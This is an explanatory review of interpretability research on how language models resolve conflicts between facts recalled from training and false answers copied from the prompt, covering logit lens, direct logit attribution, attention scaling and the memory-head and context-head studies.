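# Tracing Where Copied Counterfactual Answers Overtake Recalled Facts in Language Models

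## The two competing answers and how their scores are traced

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Some of its predictions rest on facts it learned in training: after "The Eiffel Tower is in", a reasonably capable model gives "Paris" the highest score. Others rest on the text in front of it, since a phrase that has occurred once is likely to occur again. The two sources can disagree. Put a false statement ahead of the same sentence and the prompt becomes

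> Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in

"Paris" is the *recalled answer*, the true completion the model learned in training. "Rome" is the *counterfactual answer*, the false completion given in the prompt. The model can produce only one of them as the next word. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Its researchers track the scores of both words through the model's layers to find where one overtakes the other and which components cause this.

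Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built 10,000 prompts of this kind, each opening with "Redefine:". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model widely used in interpretability research, scored the false word above the true one in 96 percent of them. In practice, many systems fetch documents from a database and place them in the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that trust in such a system depends on knowing whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory.

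The false statement appears only in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, so the same model given only the second sentence would still answer "Paris". Model editing changes the weights instead. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that alters a weight matrix so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris without a false statement in the prompt. Such an edit tries to replace the old fact. Here the old fact remains available, so we can trace how it competes with the false one.

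### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). A common word is often a single token, while a rarer name may take several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, the larger model that Ortu and colleagues also examined.

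The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B. A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP, and each adds its output to the vector. Writing x_l for the vector after layer l, a_l for the output of the attention block and m_l for that of the MLP,

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

This running vector is the *residual stream*. A layer can only add to it, so a later layer must add the opposite of what an earlier one wrote to undo it. A word can therefore lose either because the other word's score rises or because some component lowers its own.

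Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several *heads* (12 per layer in GPT-2 small, 32 in Pythia-6.9B) working side by side, and their outputs add up to a_l. For a given position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for position i itself and for every earlier position j. A function called the softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then writes the weighted sum

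Σ_j A_ij v_j

into the stream at position i. Here v_j is what the head would write if it attended to position j alone: the vector at j, normalized and multiplied by the head's own value and output matrices. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

Attention heads can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In the running example, the second "Eiffel Tower" can therefore carry information about "Rome", but the first cannot because it comes before "Rome". The model makes its prediction at the *last position*, the final "in". The other two positions of interest are the *subject position*, where the tower's name appears (twice in this prompt), and the *counterfactual position*, where "Rome" appears.

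The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An MLP at the final "in" therefore cannot copy "Rome" from the first sentence. It can only work on information that attention has already brought to that position, which it may well strengthen or weaken.

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, also called the unembedding matrix. The matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the product yields one number per token, its *logit*. A second use of the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

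P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary.

### Why only gaps between logits count

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because every exponential in the numerator and denominator is multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits have no absolute scale. Whether a logit of 15 for "Paris" is high or low depends on the other logits.

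Between two words the sum over the vocabulary drops out as well:

P(Rome) / P(Paris) = exp(z_Rome − z_Paris)

The difference in the exponent is the *logit gap* Δ, the logit of the counterfactual answer minus that of the recalled answer. At Δ = 0 the two words are equally likely. At Δ = 0.7 "Rome" is about twice as likely as "Paris", and at Δ = −0.7 about half as likely. If both logits rise by the same amount and the other tokens' logits stay fixed, both words become more likely, but the odds between them don't change.

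For the same reason, graphs that show each answer's logit climbing through the layers can mislead. Adding one fixed vector to every token's entry in the output matrix shifts all the logits at a given position and layer by the same amount, so every prediction stays the same. But the curve for "Paris" across layers changes, and depending on the vector, it can rise faster, rise more slowly or fall. The curve for Δ does not change, so a claim about where the two answers separate has to be about Δ.

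### Reading the stream before the end

Logits exist, strictly, only at the output. To ask which answer is ahead halfway up the network one needs some way of scoring the intermediate vectors. The usual one is the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final steps to the vector after layer l, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

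logits at layer l = W_U norm(x_l)

where norm is the normalization that the model applies before its output matrix. It is not obvious that this should give anything sensible. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end, computing exactly the same function, and the lens would return gibberish all the way up. The post's explanation for why it mostly works is that layers add to the stream, which tends to keep the same directions in use from one layer to the next. In GPT-2 the readouts typically moved from nonsense, or words of roughly the right kind, towards the final prediction, often getting close to it well before the last layer.

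The lens works at any position. Lincroft and colleagues show a readout at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the vector at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The model may not go on to use either word. They caution that the lens is an approximation, since later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information that later layers depend on may never appear near the top. The original post gives an example that involves copying. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly copied "plasma" the second time, but the word appeared in the readouts only in the very last layers. The model must have carried it through earlier layers in a form the lens did not detect, and the lens is least reliable in early layers.

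### Splitting a logit into its parts

The logit lens gives a running total. *Direct logit attribution* gives the separate entries. Since the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the attention blocks and MLPs added, and since multiplication by W_U distributes over a sum, the final logits also split into parts (setting normalization aside for the moment). At the last position,

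- the attention block in layer l contributes W_U a_l,
- the MLP in layer l contributes W_U m_l,
- head h in layer l contributes W_U a_(l,h), where a_(l,h) is that head's share of a_l.

Each product is a list of amounts, one per vocabulary token. Subtracting the amount for "Paris" from the amount for "Rome" gives the component's contribution to Δ, which is positive when the component favours the counterfactual answer and negative when it favours the recalled one. Ferrando and colleagues also split each head's effect by position. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so one can calculate how much of its effect on "Rome" came from the counterfactual position and how much came from elsewhere.

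A head's contribution to a logit difference does not show which of the two logits changed. A head with a contribution of −1 may have raised "Paris" by 1, lowered "Rome" by 1, or raised both but "Paris" by 1 more. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the two changes separately, preferably alongside the changes for other tokens, because lowering every logit by 1 leaves the output probabilities the same.

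A hypothetical three-layer model with made-up numbers shows how the two words' scores are traced. The starting vector adds nothing to either word's score, and there is no normalization.

| Component | Adds to Paris | Adds to Rome | Paris so far | Rome so far | Gap Δ after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
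| Layer 2 attention | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | +0.7 |
| Layer 3 attention | 0.0 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

"Paris" leads narrowly after layer 1. In layer 2, attention adds a large amount to the score for "Rome" at the last position, and "Rome" overtakes "Paris". "Paris" still wins, at odds of about 1.2 to 1, because the attention block in layer 3 subtracts 0.9 from the score for "Rome". No component in layer 3 adds to the score for "Paris", and all of its support comes from layers 1 and 2. Someone who saw only the final gap might wrongly credit layer 3 with recalling the fact.

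The attribution is "direct" because it records only what each block wrote in a given run, which doesn't tell us what the blocks would write in a different one. Suppose we removed the attention block in layer 2. Subtracting its row from the table predicts a final score of 0.9 for "Paris" and −0.6 for "Rome". But layer 3 reads the stream that layer 2 wrote to. If layer 3 lowered the score for "Rome" only because "Rome" was already ahead, then without layer 2 it might write nothing, and "Rome" would finish at 0.3.

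### What normalization does to the sums

In real models the table would not add up exactly. GPT-2's normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scaling and offset. Because σ depends on the whole vector, what one component writes also changes the divisor for what the others wrote. The standard remedy, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, is to treat σ as a constant, which makes the sums exact again for the run being analyzed.

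Authors write this calculation differently, and some of the differences affect the scores. Ortu and colleagues give a block's contribution as W_U a_l, without the division. If the learned scaling is folded into W_U, this changes every contribution in a given prompt by the same factor, so their signs and relative sizes stay the same. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each layer's output separately before multiplying by W_U. The parts then no longer sum to the final logit, and a layer that wrote a little of "Rome" would get the same score as one that wrote a hundred times as much in the same direction. The logit lens has a milder version of this problem because it divides by the σ of whichever layer it reads, so the gap can widen or narrow between two layers because σ changed.

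Holding σ constant can cause large errors in direct logit attribution. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the attribution was off by 49 percent of the true effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. The two are equal in a version of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. The 49 percent applies to single logits on general text, and attribution is probably more reliable for Δ, the gap between two answers. Removing a head changes σ, which rescales the rest of the logit. For Δ, this rescales only the rest of the gap, which is usually much smaller than either logit. The attribution should therefore get the sign and rough size right for a head that writes strongly to one of the two words, but it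 is less reliable for small contributions.

### Scaling an attention weight

The logit lens and direct logit attribution only read a run of the model. To test whether a head matters, researchers change something and let the later layers recompute. In this literature the usual change is *attention scaling*. Ortu and colleagues pick one head, take the weight with which the last position i attends to the counterfactual position j, and multiply it by a factor α:

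A_ij ← α · A_ij

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes that position's contribution to the head. The multiplication happens after the softmax, so the other weights stay the same and the row no longer sums to one. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Rome" and 0.4 elsewhere, α = 5 raises the 0.6 to 3.0 and the row total to 3.4, whereas the total in an unmodified run is always one. Scaling before the softmax would have been a different experiment, because the extra weight on "Rome" would have been taken from other positions and the total would have stayed at one.

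By the formula for a head's output, the change multiplies the contribution from the counterfactual position, A_ij v_j, by α and leaves the rest untouched. So the procedure scales the effect that attending to "Rome" already had, whether that effect raises or lowers the word's score. In the invented model, suppose the attention block in layer 3 is a single head and that its −0.9 comes entirely from the counterfactual position. With α = 2 the head subtracts 1.8, "Rome" ends at 0.0 and the gap widens to −1.1. With α = 0 it subtracts nothing and "Rome" wins by 0.7. The two answers tie at α ≈ 0.78. More attention to the false word makes the true one more likely here because this head lowers the score of the word it attends to instead of copying it.

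One can also multiply all of a head's weights by α, which scales its whole output. Campregher and colleagues believe that an earlier paper by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did this, although the paper does not specify. They suspect that the difference in procedure explains some of the disagreement between that paper's results and those of Ortu and colleagues. The choice hardly matters for a head that attends almost only to "Rome", but if a head also attends to the subject position, scaling the whole head strengthens both effects.

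### The CounterFact prompts

Most of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test their model-editing method. Its 21,919 records are derived from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and paraphrased sentence templates. Each record holds a subject, a relation, the true object and a false one. The false object comes from other facts with the same relation, so both objects are the same kind of thing, such as two cities or two languages. One example is "The official language of Australia is Indonesian". Meng and colleagues wanted false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability, so that an edit would have to change its predictions substantially.

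Ortu and colleagues kept only records whose answers are single tokens. The methods above need this because each logit belongs to one token. "New York" is two tokens in GPT-2, so it has no logit of its own. They also required the model to complete the plain sentence correctly when no false statement preceded it. This is meant to ensure that there is a fact to recall, though a correct completion may have other causes. They then drew 10,000 prompts at random from the remaining records.

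Even on these prompts, the model may answer with neither word. Δ compares only two of some 50,000 tokens, so a negative value means that "Paris" scored higher than "Rome", but another token may have scored higher than both. When Campregher and colleagues repeated the attention-scaling experiments, they counted other answers as a third outcome, and the share of these answers grew once α became large. The filter for correct completions also depends on the model. GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each have their own set of 10,000 prompts, so a difference between their success rates reflects the choice of facts as well as the models.

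## The view that recall and copying run through separate attention heads

The simplest account of the competition between "Paris" and "Rome" is that they reach the last position through different attention heads. Some heads retrieve the true completion from what the model learned in training, others copy the false one from the prompt, and the answer depends on which group contributes more strongly at that position. If this is right, weakening one group should make the model give the other answer. The account builds on two mechanisms that researchers first described separately, in prompts without conflicting answers.

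### How a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, recalls facts. They ran 1,000 factual sentences through the model three times each. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the normal run, at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the probability came back. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this seemed to come from MLPs, because restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues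 concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last position.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same model and the larger GPT-J, and divided recall into three steps. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", MLPs in the early layers first add information about the tower to the vector at the subject's last token, "Tower", a process the researchers call enrichment. Next, attention carries information about the relation, "is in", to the last position. Finally, heads in later layers attend from the last position to the subject and write the attribute that fits the relation, "Paris". The researchers inferred the order of the last two steps by blocking attention from the last position to other words.

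To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost half. Switching off the early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent. For the final step, they checked whether the top token in each block's output at the last position matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block matched for 68.2 percent of the queries, and at least one MLP for 31.3 percent.

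The heads store part of the fact themselves, rather than only carrying a finished answer. Where an attention block met the test, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the readout at the subject. In 30.2 percent of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Scaling a head could therefore plausibly strengthen or weaken recall. How much of the fact the heads store seems to vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds facts more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based ones.

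### How a model copies from the prompt

Copying does not require a stored fact. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that can continue any repeated sequence. In the running example, a head in an earlier layer attends from "Rome" to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream at "Rome" that the preceding token was "in". At the final "in", a head in a later layer, called the *induction head*, attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Rome" and raises that token's logit.

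Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Random tokens rule out recall, since the model has never learned what comes next. They had causal evidence that induction heads contribute to learning from the prompt in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance when predicting artificial token sequences, and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

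Recall and copying both end in attention heads at the last position, which attend to the subject for recall and to the counterfactual word for copying. It is unclear from these descriptions whether a single head can do both.

### One memory head in Pythia-1.4B

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested recall against copying. They built 62,992 prompts from 248 countries and their capitals, each with a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", then a question asking for Poland's capital and the cue "A:". They let the model write a sentence and checked whether it contained London or Warsaw. Pythia-1.4B gave the counterfactual answer 26 percent of the time and the recalled answer 43 percent. The remaining 31 percent of its sentences counted as neither.

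The model has 384 heads. To find the important ones, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts on which it had given the counterfactual answer and 100 on which it had given the recalled one, and used direct logit attribution to compute each head's contribution to the logit gap Δ. The contributions varied from batch to batch, but a few heads consistently shifted Δ in one direction. Yu and colleagues then scaled these heads on the same 200 prompts and kept the most effective one for each answer. The *memory head*, which favours the recalled answer, was L15H7.

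The number of the *in-context head*, which favours the counterfactual answer, is less certain. It is L19H14 in the graphs of the scaling experiments, L19H12 in a table of the selected heads, and L19H4 in an analysis of its weights. The scaling results most probably belong to L19H14, since the graphs all use that number. L19H4 may be a misprint for L19H14. If it isn't, the weight analysis concerns a head that was never scaled.

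For the main experiment, they multiplied the value vectors of L15H7 by α = −0.7, which reverses the head's output and shrinks it somewhat. (A graph in the appendix gives the factor as −1.5.) Across all prompts, counterfactual answers rose from 26 to 86.2 percent and recalled answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because changing one head out of 384 made counterfactual answers more common than recalled ones.

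A further result ties L15H7 to what the model learned in training. Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country appears in it. The unmodified model gave the recalled answer more often for countries that appeared more often. This relationship disappeared when they reversed L15H7, but it remained when they raised the in-context head, a change that added only about 12 points to the counterfactual answer.

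However, the increase to 86.2 percent overstates how often copying displaced recall. Answers that were neither city fell from 31 to about 10 percent, so roughly a third of the net gain came from prompts on which the model had not originally given the recalled answer. The generated sentences also began more often by restating the claim, as in "The capital of Poland is". Before the intervention 7,961 did so. Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92 percent of those ended in the counterfactual city.

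That opening matters because the original prompt ends in "A:", and an induction head has no earlier "A:" to match. Once the model has written "The capital of Poland is", the text repeats the false statement, and an induction head can supply "London". Reversing L15H7 may therefore have worked partly by changing how the model began its sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest that the intervention makes the model attend more to the prompt, but they did not test this.

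### Why lowering the head worked better than raising it

Raising L15H7 had much less effect than reversing it, increasing recalled answers from 43 to about 50 percent. Lowering the in-context head brought no large gain either. If the memory head simply set the strength of recall, raising it should produce many more recalled answers.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the scaling factors. Suppose the head contributes −c to Δ in a normal run. Scaling it by α changes Δ directly by (1 − α)c. The change is +1.7c at α = −0.7 but only −0.5c at α = 1.5, the upward factor in the appendix, so scaling down had more than three times the direct effect. But Yu and colleagues chose the factors by their results on the 200 prompts, so a larger upward factor presumably did no better.

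Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the study on 31 models and found that those with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85 percent of capitals when the prompt contained no false statement.

Yu and colleagues point to the MLPs. If recall also depends on MLPs, damaging the head can break recall, while amplifying the head strengthens only one step. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe such a process in GPT-2 small. In prompts about capitals, heads L9H8 and L10H0 attend to the country's name and carry it to the last position, and a later MLP then moves the residual stream towards the capital. Amplifying a head that mainly carries "Poland" would give that MLP a stronger input without supplying "Warsaw". *Three Regimes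 of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also summarizes later work in which attention heads do the copying and MLPs can overwrite the context with learned knowledge. On this reading, much of the support for the recalled answer comes from outside the attention heads, so the competition is not simply between two sets of heads.

### Geography or truth

The evidence suggests that a head that favours true capitals over false ones encodes geography rather than truth in general. Yu and colleagues split the product of each head's value and output matrices into singular vectors, which are the directions in which the head can write, and multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to see which tokens it promotes. For L15H7, one direction promotes "Italian", "Naples" and "pasta", and another promotes "Greek" and "Athens". Some others promote only similar letter combinations, such as "WM" and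 "mw". The tokens promoted by L19H4's directions formed no recognizable groups.

These lists identify a subject area, but Warsaw and London are both places, so the lists do not explain why the head promotes Warsaw over London. That must depend on the information at the positions the head attends to. Lv and colleagues come closer to showing the lookup. In GPT-2 small, the weights of L9H8 produce some correct capitals even from a country's starting vector alone, and the head is inactive on other tasks.

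Yu and colleagues also scaled their two heads by the same factors on CounterFact, which includes facts about companies, people and dates. The interventions lowered the shares of both recalled and copied answers and raised the share of answers that were neither. A general truth head should have shifted answers from one kind to the other, as L15H7 did for capitals. This result doesn't prove that L15H7 is purely geographic, because Yu and colleagues did not retune the factors and the prompts have a different form. Reading the weights also has limits, because a second memory head, L11H11, had a similar effect on capitals but its weights showed no such geographic pattern.

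### From one head to many

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) stated the view in its most general form in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They divided the important heads in the middle and later layers into *memory heads* and *context heads*, and proposed that the two groups may play mutually exclusive roles when memory and context conflict. As in the CounterFact experiments, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

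To score a head for copying, they replaced the false capital with a marker for an unknown word and recorded each head's output. They then returned to the original prompt and swapped in one head's recorded output, holding every other head at its original output. The head's score was the resulting change in the difference between the two answers' probabilities. This method keeps the other heads from responding to the change, which the gradient-based score they had tried first did not do. After scoring the heads, they removed a small percentage of them, choosing those that worked against the answer they wanted.

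Across eight models, removing heads to favour recall raised the average share of recalled answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing heads to favour the prompt raised the share of counterfactual answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. The limit of about 50 percent that Yu and colleagues met is therefore not a general limit on steering a model towards recall through its heads. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the models and the selection of questions differ. Still, the most likely explanation is that the models could already retrieve the capital, but several copying heads together outweighed it. If so, removing those heads would help more than amplifying one memory head.

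Jin and colleagues also claimed that the memory heads they identified are universal, because heads chosen using capitals worked for other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the effect was weaker outside capitals. Recalled answers rose from 59.2 to 97.9 percent for capitals, from 42.2 to 74.4 percent for official languages, and from 41.5 to only 53.1 percent for continents. All these relations concern geography, so the test could not show whether the heads are universal or specific to geography.

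In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) extended the test to athletes, books and companies, again removing heads chosen using the data on capitals. In Gemma, a small Google model, this raised accuracy on capitals from 15.1 to 64.3 percent after a one-sentence false statement, but lowered it on book authors from 7.7 to 4.8 percent. In Llama-2-7B, the same method raised accuracy on book authors from 47.0 to 92.0 percent. Whether the heads play the same role outside geography therefore depends on the model.

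### Heads that change roles

The harder problem for the view is that a head's role can depend on the prompt. Jin and colleagues had already found an example. When they gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a capital, the model chose the true one 97.6 percent of the time, apparently by copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it through the subject. In such a prompt, a copying head can favour the true answer.

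Li and colleagues tested individual heads in Gemma under two kinds of conflict. One was a single false sentence, such as one naming Beijing as the capital of France. The other was a paragraph that opened with a similar sentence and then described Beijing as the heart of France. They selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the counterfactual answer in the one-sentence prompts, then removed the same heads in the paragraph prompts. The table gives the changes in probability.

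| Head removed | One sentence: counterfactual | One sentence: recalled | Paragraph: counterfactual | Paragraph: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads", which is confusing because removing them helps the counterfactual answer. In Jin and colleagues' terminology, all four are memory heads in the one-sentence prompts, but L9H3 and L13H5 behave like context heads in the paragraph prompts.

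Fouilhé and colleagues summarize this as heads switching roles when the degree of conflict "changes slightly", but the change was not slight. The paragraph repeats the false capital several times and ends in a question and answer instead of the plain continuation used in the one-sentence prompt. Any of these differences might have reversed the two heads' roles.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues measured probabilities, not logits. In the paragraph prompts, the recalled answer started at a probability of about 0.03, so it had little room to fall, and removing almost any layer's attention block or MLP raised it. Some of the apparent switching may be general damage that lowered the probability of the copied word. General damage can't be the whole explanation, since removing L8H0 or L15H6 in the same prompts still helped the counterfactual answer.

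Heads also interact. In the paragraph prompts, removing the head with the largest individual effect raised the probability of the recalled answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing any one of the ten alone had increased the probability, but removing earlier heads changes the residual stream that later heads read.

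Li and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how one head could do both jobs. It has two layers with one head each. The first head records each position's preceding token, as in induction. The second attends both to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and to the subject. Its output matrix maps ordinary words to themselves, which is copying, and subjects to their attributes, which is recall. Writing a for the strength of attention to each source and b for the strength of the output it triggers, the recalled answer wins when

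exp(a_recall) · b_recall > exp(a_copy) · b_copy

The exponentials come from the softmax. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, ordinary training produces a head that does both recall and copying. But their model has only one head in its second layer, so it has to use that head for both. The proof shows that a shared head is possible, but gives little evidence about whether a model with hundreds of heads would use separate ones.

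A head's label can also depend on how researchers look for it. *Contextual heads* control how much attention a model gives to the relevant part of its prompt, and *retrieval heads* copy tokens from the prompt to the output. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) finds that the top 20 heads of each kind in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct have only 5 in common.

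A narrower version of the view is still consistent with these results, because some heads have effects stable enough to steer the answer across subjects. Li and colleagues searched for heads that, when scaled, helped the recalled answer or at least did not hurt it, whether the prompt contained no false statement, one false sentence or a false paragraph. They ran the model once to save these heads' outputs, then ran it again and added scaled copies of the saved outputs, so that changes to early heads would not distort the corrections at later ones. In Gemma, average accuracy across six kinds of fact rose from 11.3 to 75.3 percent for one-sentence conflicts and from 0.2 to 73.4 percent for paragraphs, although they had chosen the heads using only facts about capitals. These heads may well be mostly copying heads, since suppressing a copy requires no knowledge of geography, sport or books.

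## The view that late attention to the counterfactual word decides the contest

Ortu and colleagues found that the two heads in GPT-2 small that most favour the recalled answer, "Paris", attend strongly to the position of the counterfactual word, "Rome", and help "Paris" by lowering the score of "Rome". If separate heads recalled facts and copied from the prompt, a head that favours "Paris" should instead attend to the subject, the Eiffel Tower. On the late-attention view, several heads in the second half of the network copy "Rome" to the last position, a few heads near the end lower its score, and the balance between them decides the answer.

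Ortu and colleagues also framed the question that later studies took up of how recall or copying comes to dominate when a prompt triggers both. They called this the *competition of mechanisms* and tracked each mechanism through the word it should produce, counting a rising logit for "Paris" as a sign of recall and a rising logit for "Rome" as a sign of copying. This is a reasonable starting point, but logits can change for other reasons. They also found that "Paris" can become more likely without any head retrieving it.

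### The prompts and a flaw in their selection

Ortu and colleagues gave 10,000 "Redefine" prompts to each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They focus on GPT-2 small and use the larger Pythia-6.9B as a check in an appendix. One prompt states that Google developed the iPhone, so "Apple" is the recalled answer and "Google" is the counterfactual one.

The prompts were meant to use only facts that the model completes correctly when no false statement comes first. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested the released prompts without the false statements. GPT-2 small ranked the true word first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 sentences, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. In nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, the true word competed less strongly with the false one than intended.

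The flaw does not explain the main result. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and kept only the prompts where the model completed the plain sentence correctly and then gave one of the two answers to the prompt itself. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small still chose the counterfactual answer for 95 percent of its prompts, and the traces through the layers closely matched the original ones.

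### Where each answer is readable

Ortu and colleagues began by applying the logit lens at every position and layer and averaging the results over the prompts. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the recalled answer's logit is highest at the subject position. The first MLP raises it there from 3.3 to 13.1 in the first sentence and from 9.7 to 13.5 in the second. The counterfactual answer's logit is highest at its own position. After the first attention block it averages 19.8, and in most prompts it is the highest in the vocabulary. The counterfactual answer stays among the top 20 tokens there for the first five layers and ranks between 20th and 70th towards the end of the network. By then both answers have high logits at the last position.

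The high score of "Rome" at its own position doesn't show that the model has marked "Rome" as a candidate answer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into starting vectors and final vectors into logits. The starting vector for "Rome" is therefore closely related to the vector that the logit lens uses to score "Rome", so the score would be high even if the model never used the word.

The logit for "Paris" at the subject position is more interesting because the word is not in the prompt. It fits Geva and colleagues' account that early MLPs add a subject's attributes to its vector. But 3.3 and 13.1 are logits for one token, and part of the rise may be common to many tokens. Dotsinski and colleagues also trace much of the effect to subjects that contain the answer, such as "Nintendo DS Lite", which would mean the model is reading the answer from the prompt rather than recalling it.

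In the final layers, the recalled answer also has a high logit at a third position, the "in" just before "Rome", which ends the first sentence's relation. The model has not yet processed the false word there, so it is completing an ordinary factual sentence, and we would expect a high score for "Paris". The second "in" can attend to the first, so "Paris" could reach the last position through the first "in" instead of directly from the tower's name. In Pythia-6.9B, Dotsinski and colleagues found the recalled answer most strongly at the first relation, especially its last token, and not at the subject. They add that Ortu and colleagues' own results for Pythia don't support the claim about the subject position either.

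### When the false word pulls ahead

At the last position, the two answers' logits rise together at first. After about the fifth layer, the counterfactual answer's logit rises faster than the recalled answer's. It falls slightly in the last layer but is still higher in 96 percent of prompts.

The height of these curves differs between versions of the paper. In one, the logits rise from below 1 to about 15, while in another the counterfactual answer's logit peaks at 30 in layer 10. A change in vector normalization, or a constant added to every logit, could produce this difference. The two words rank in the same order in both versions. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, avoided part of this problem by repeating the GPT-2 traces with the logits put through a softmax, which removes any constant shared by all tokens. They too found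 that the competition emerges mainly in the later layers.

In GPT-2 small, the copied and recalled answers were roughly level before they separated. On average, no block in the first five layers changed the gap between them much, so the recalled answer, "Paris", probably never had a clear lead. It would therefore be slightly wrong to say that the copied answer overtook it.

The 96 percent figure also averages over prompts of different difficulty. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by how similar the two answers are. They measured similarity with Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Models produced the recalled answer more often when the two words were more similar, and this trend was generally stronger in larger models. The researchers interpret this as a stronger recall mechanism.

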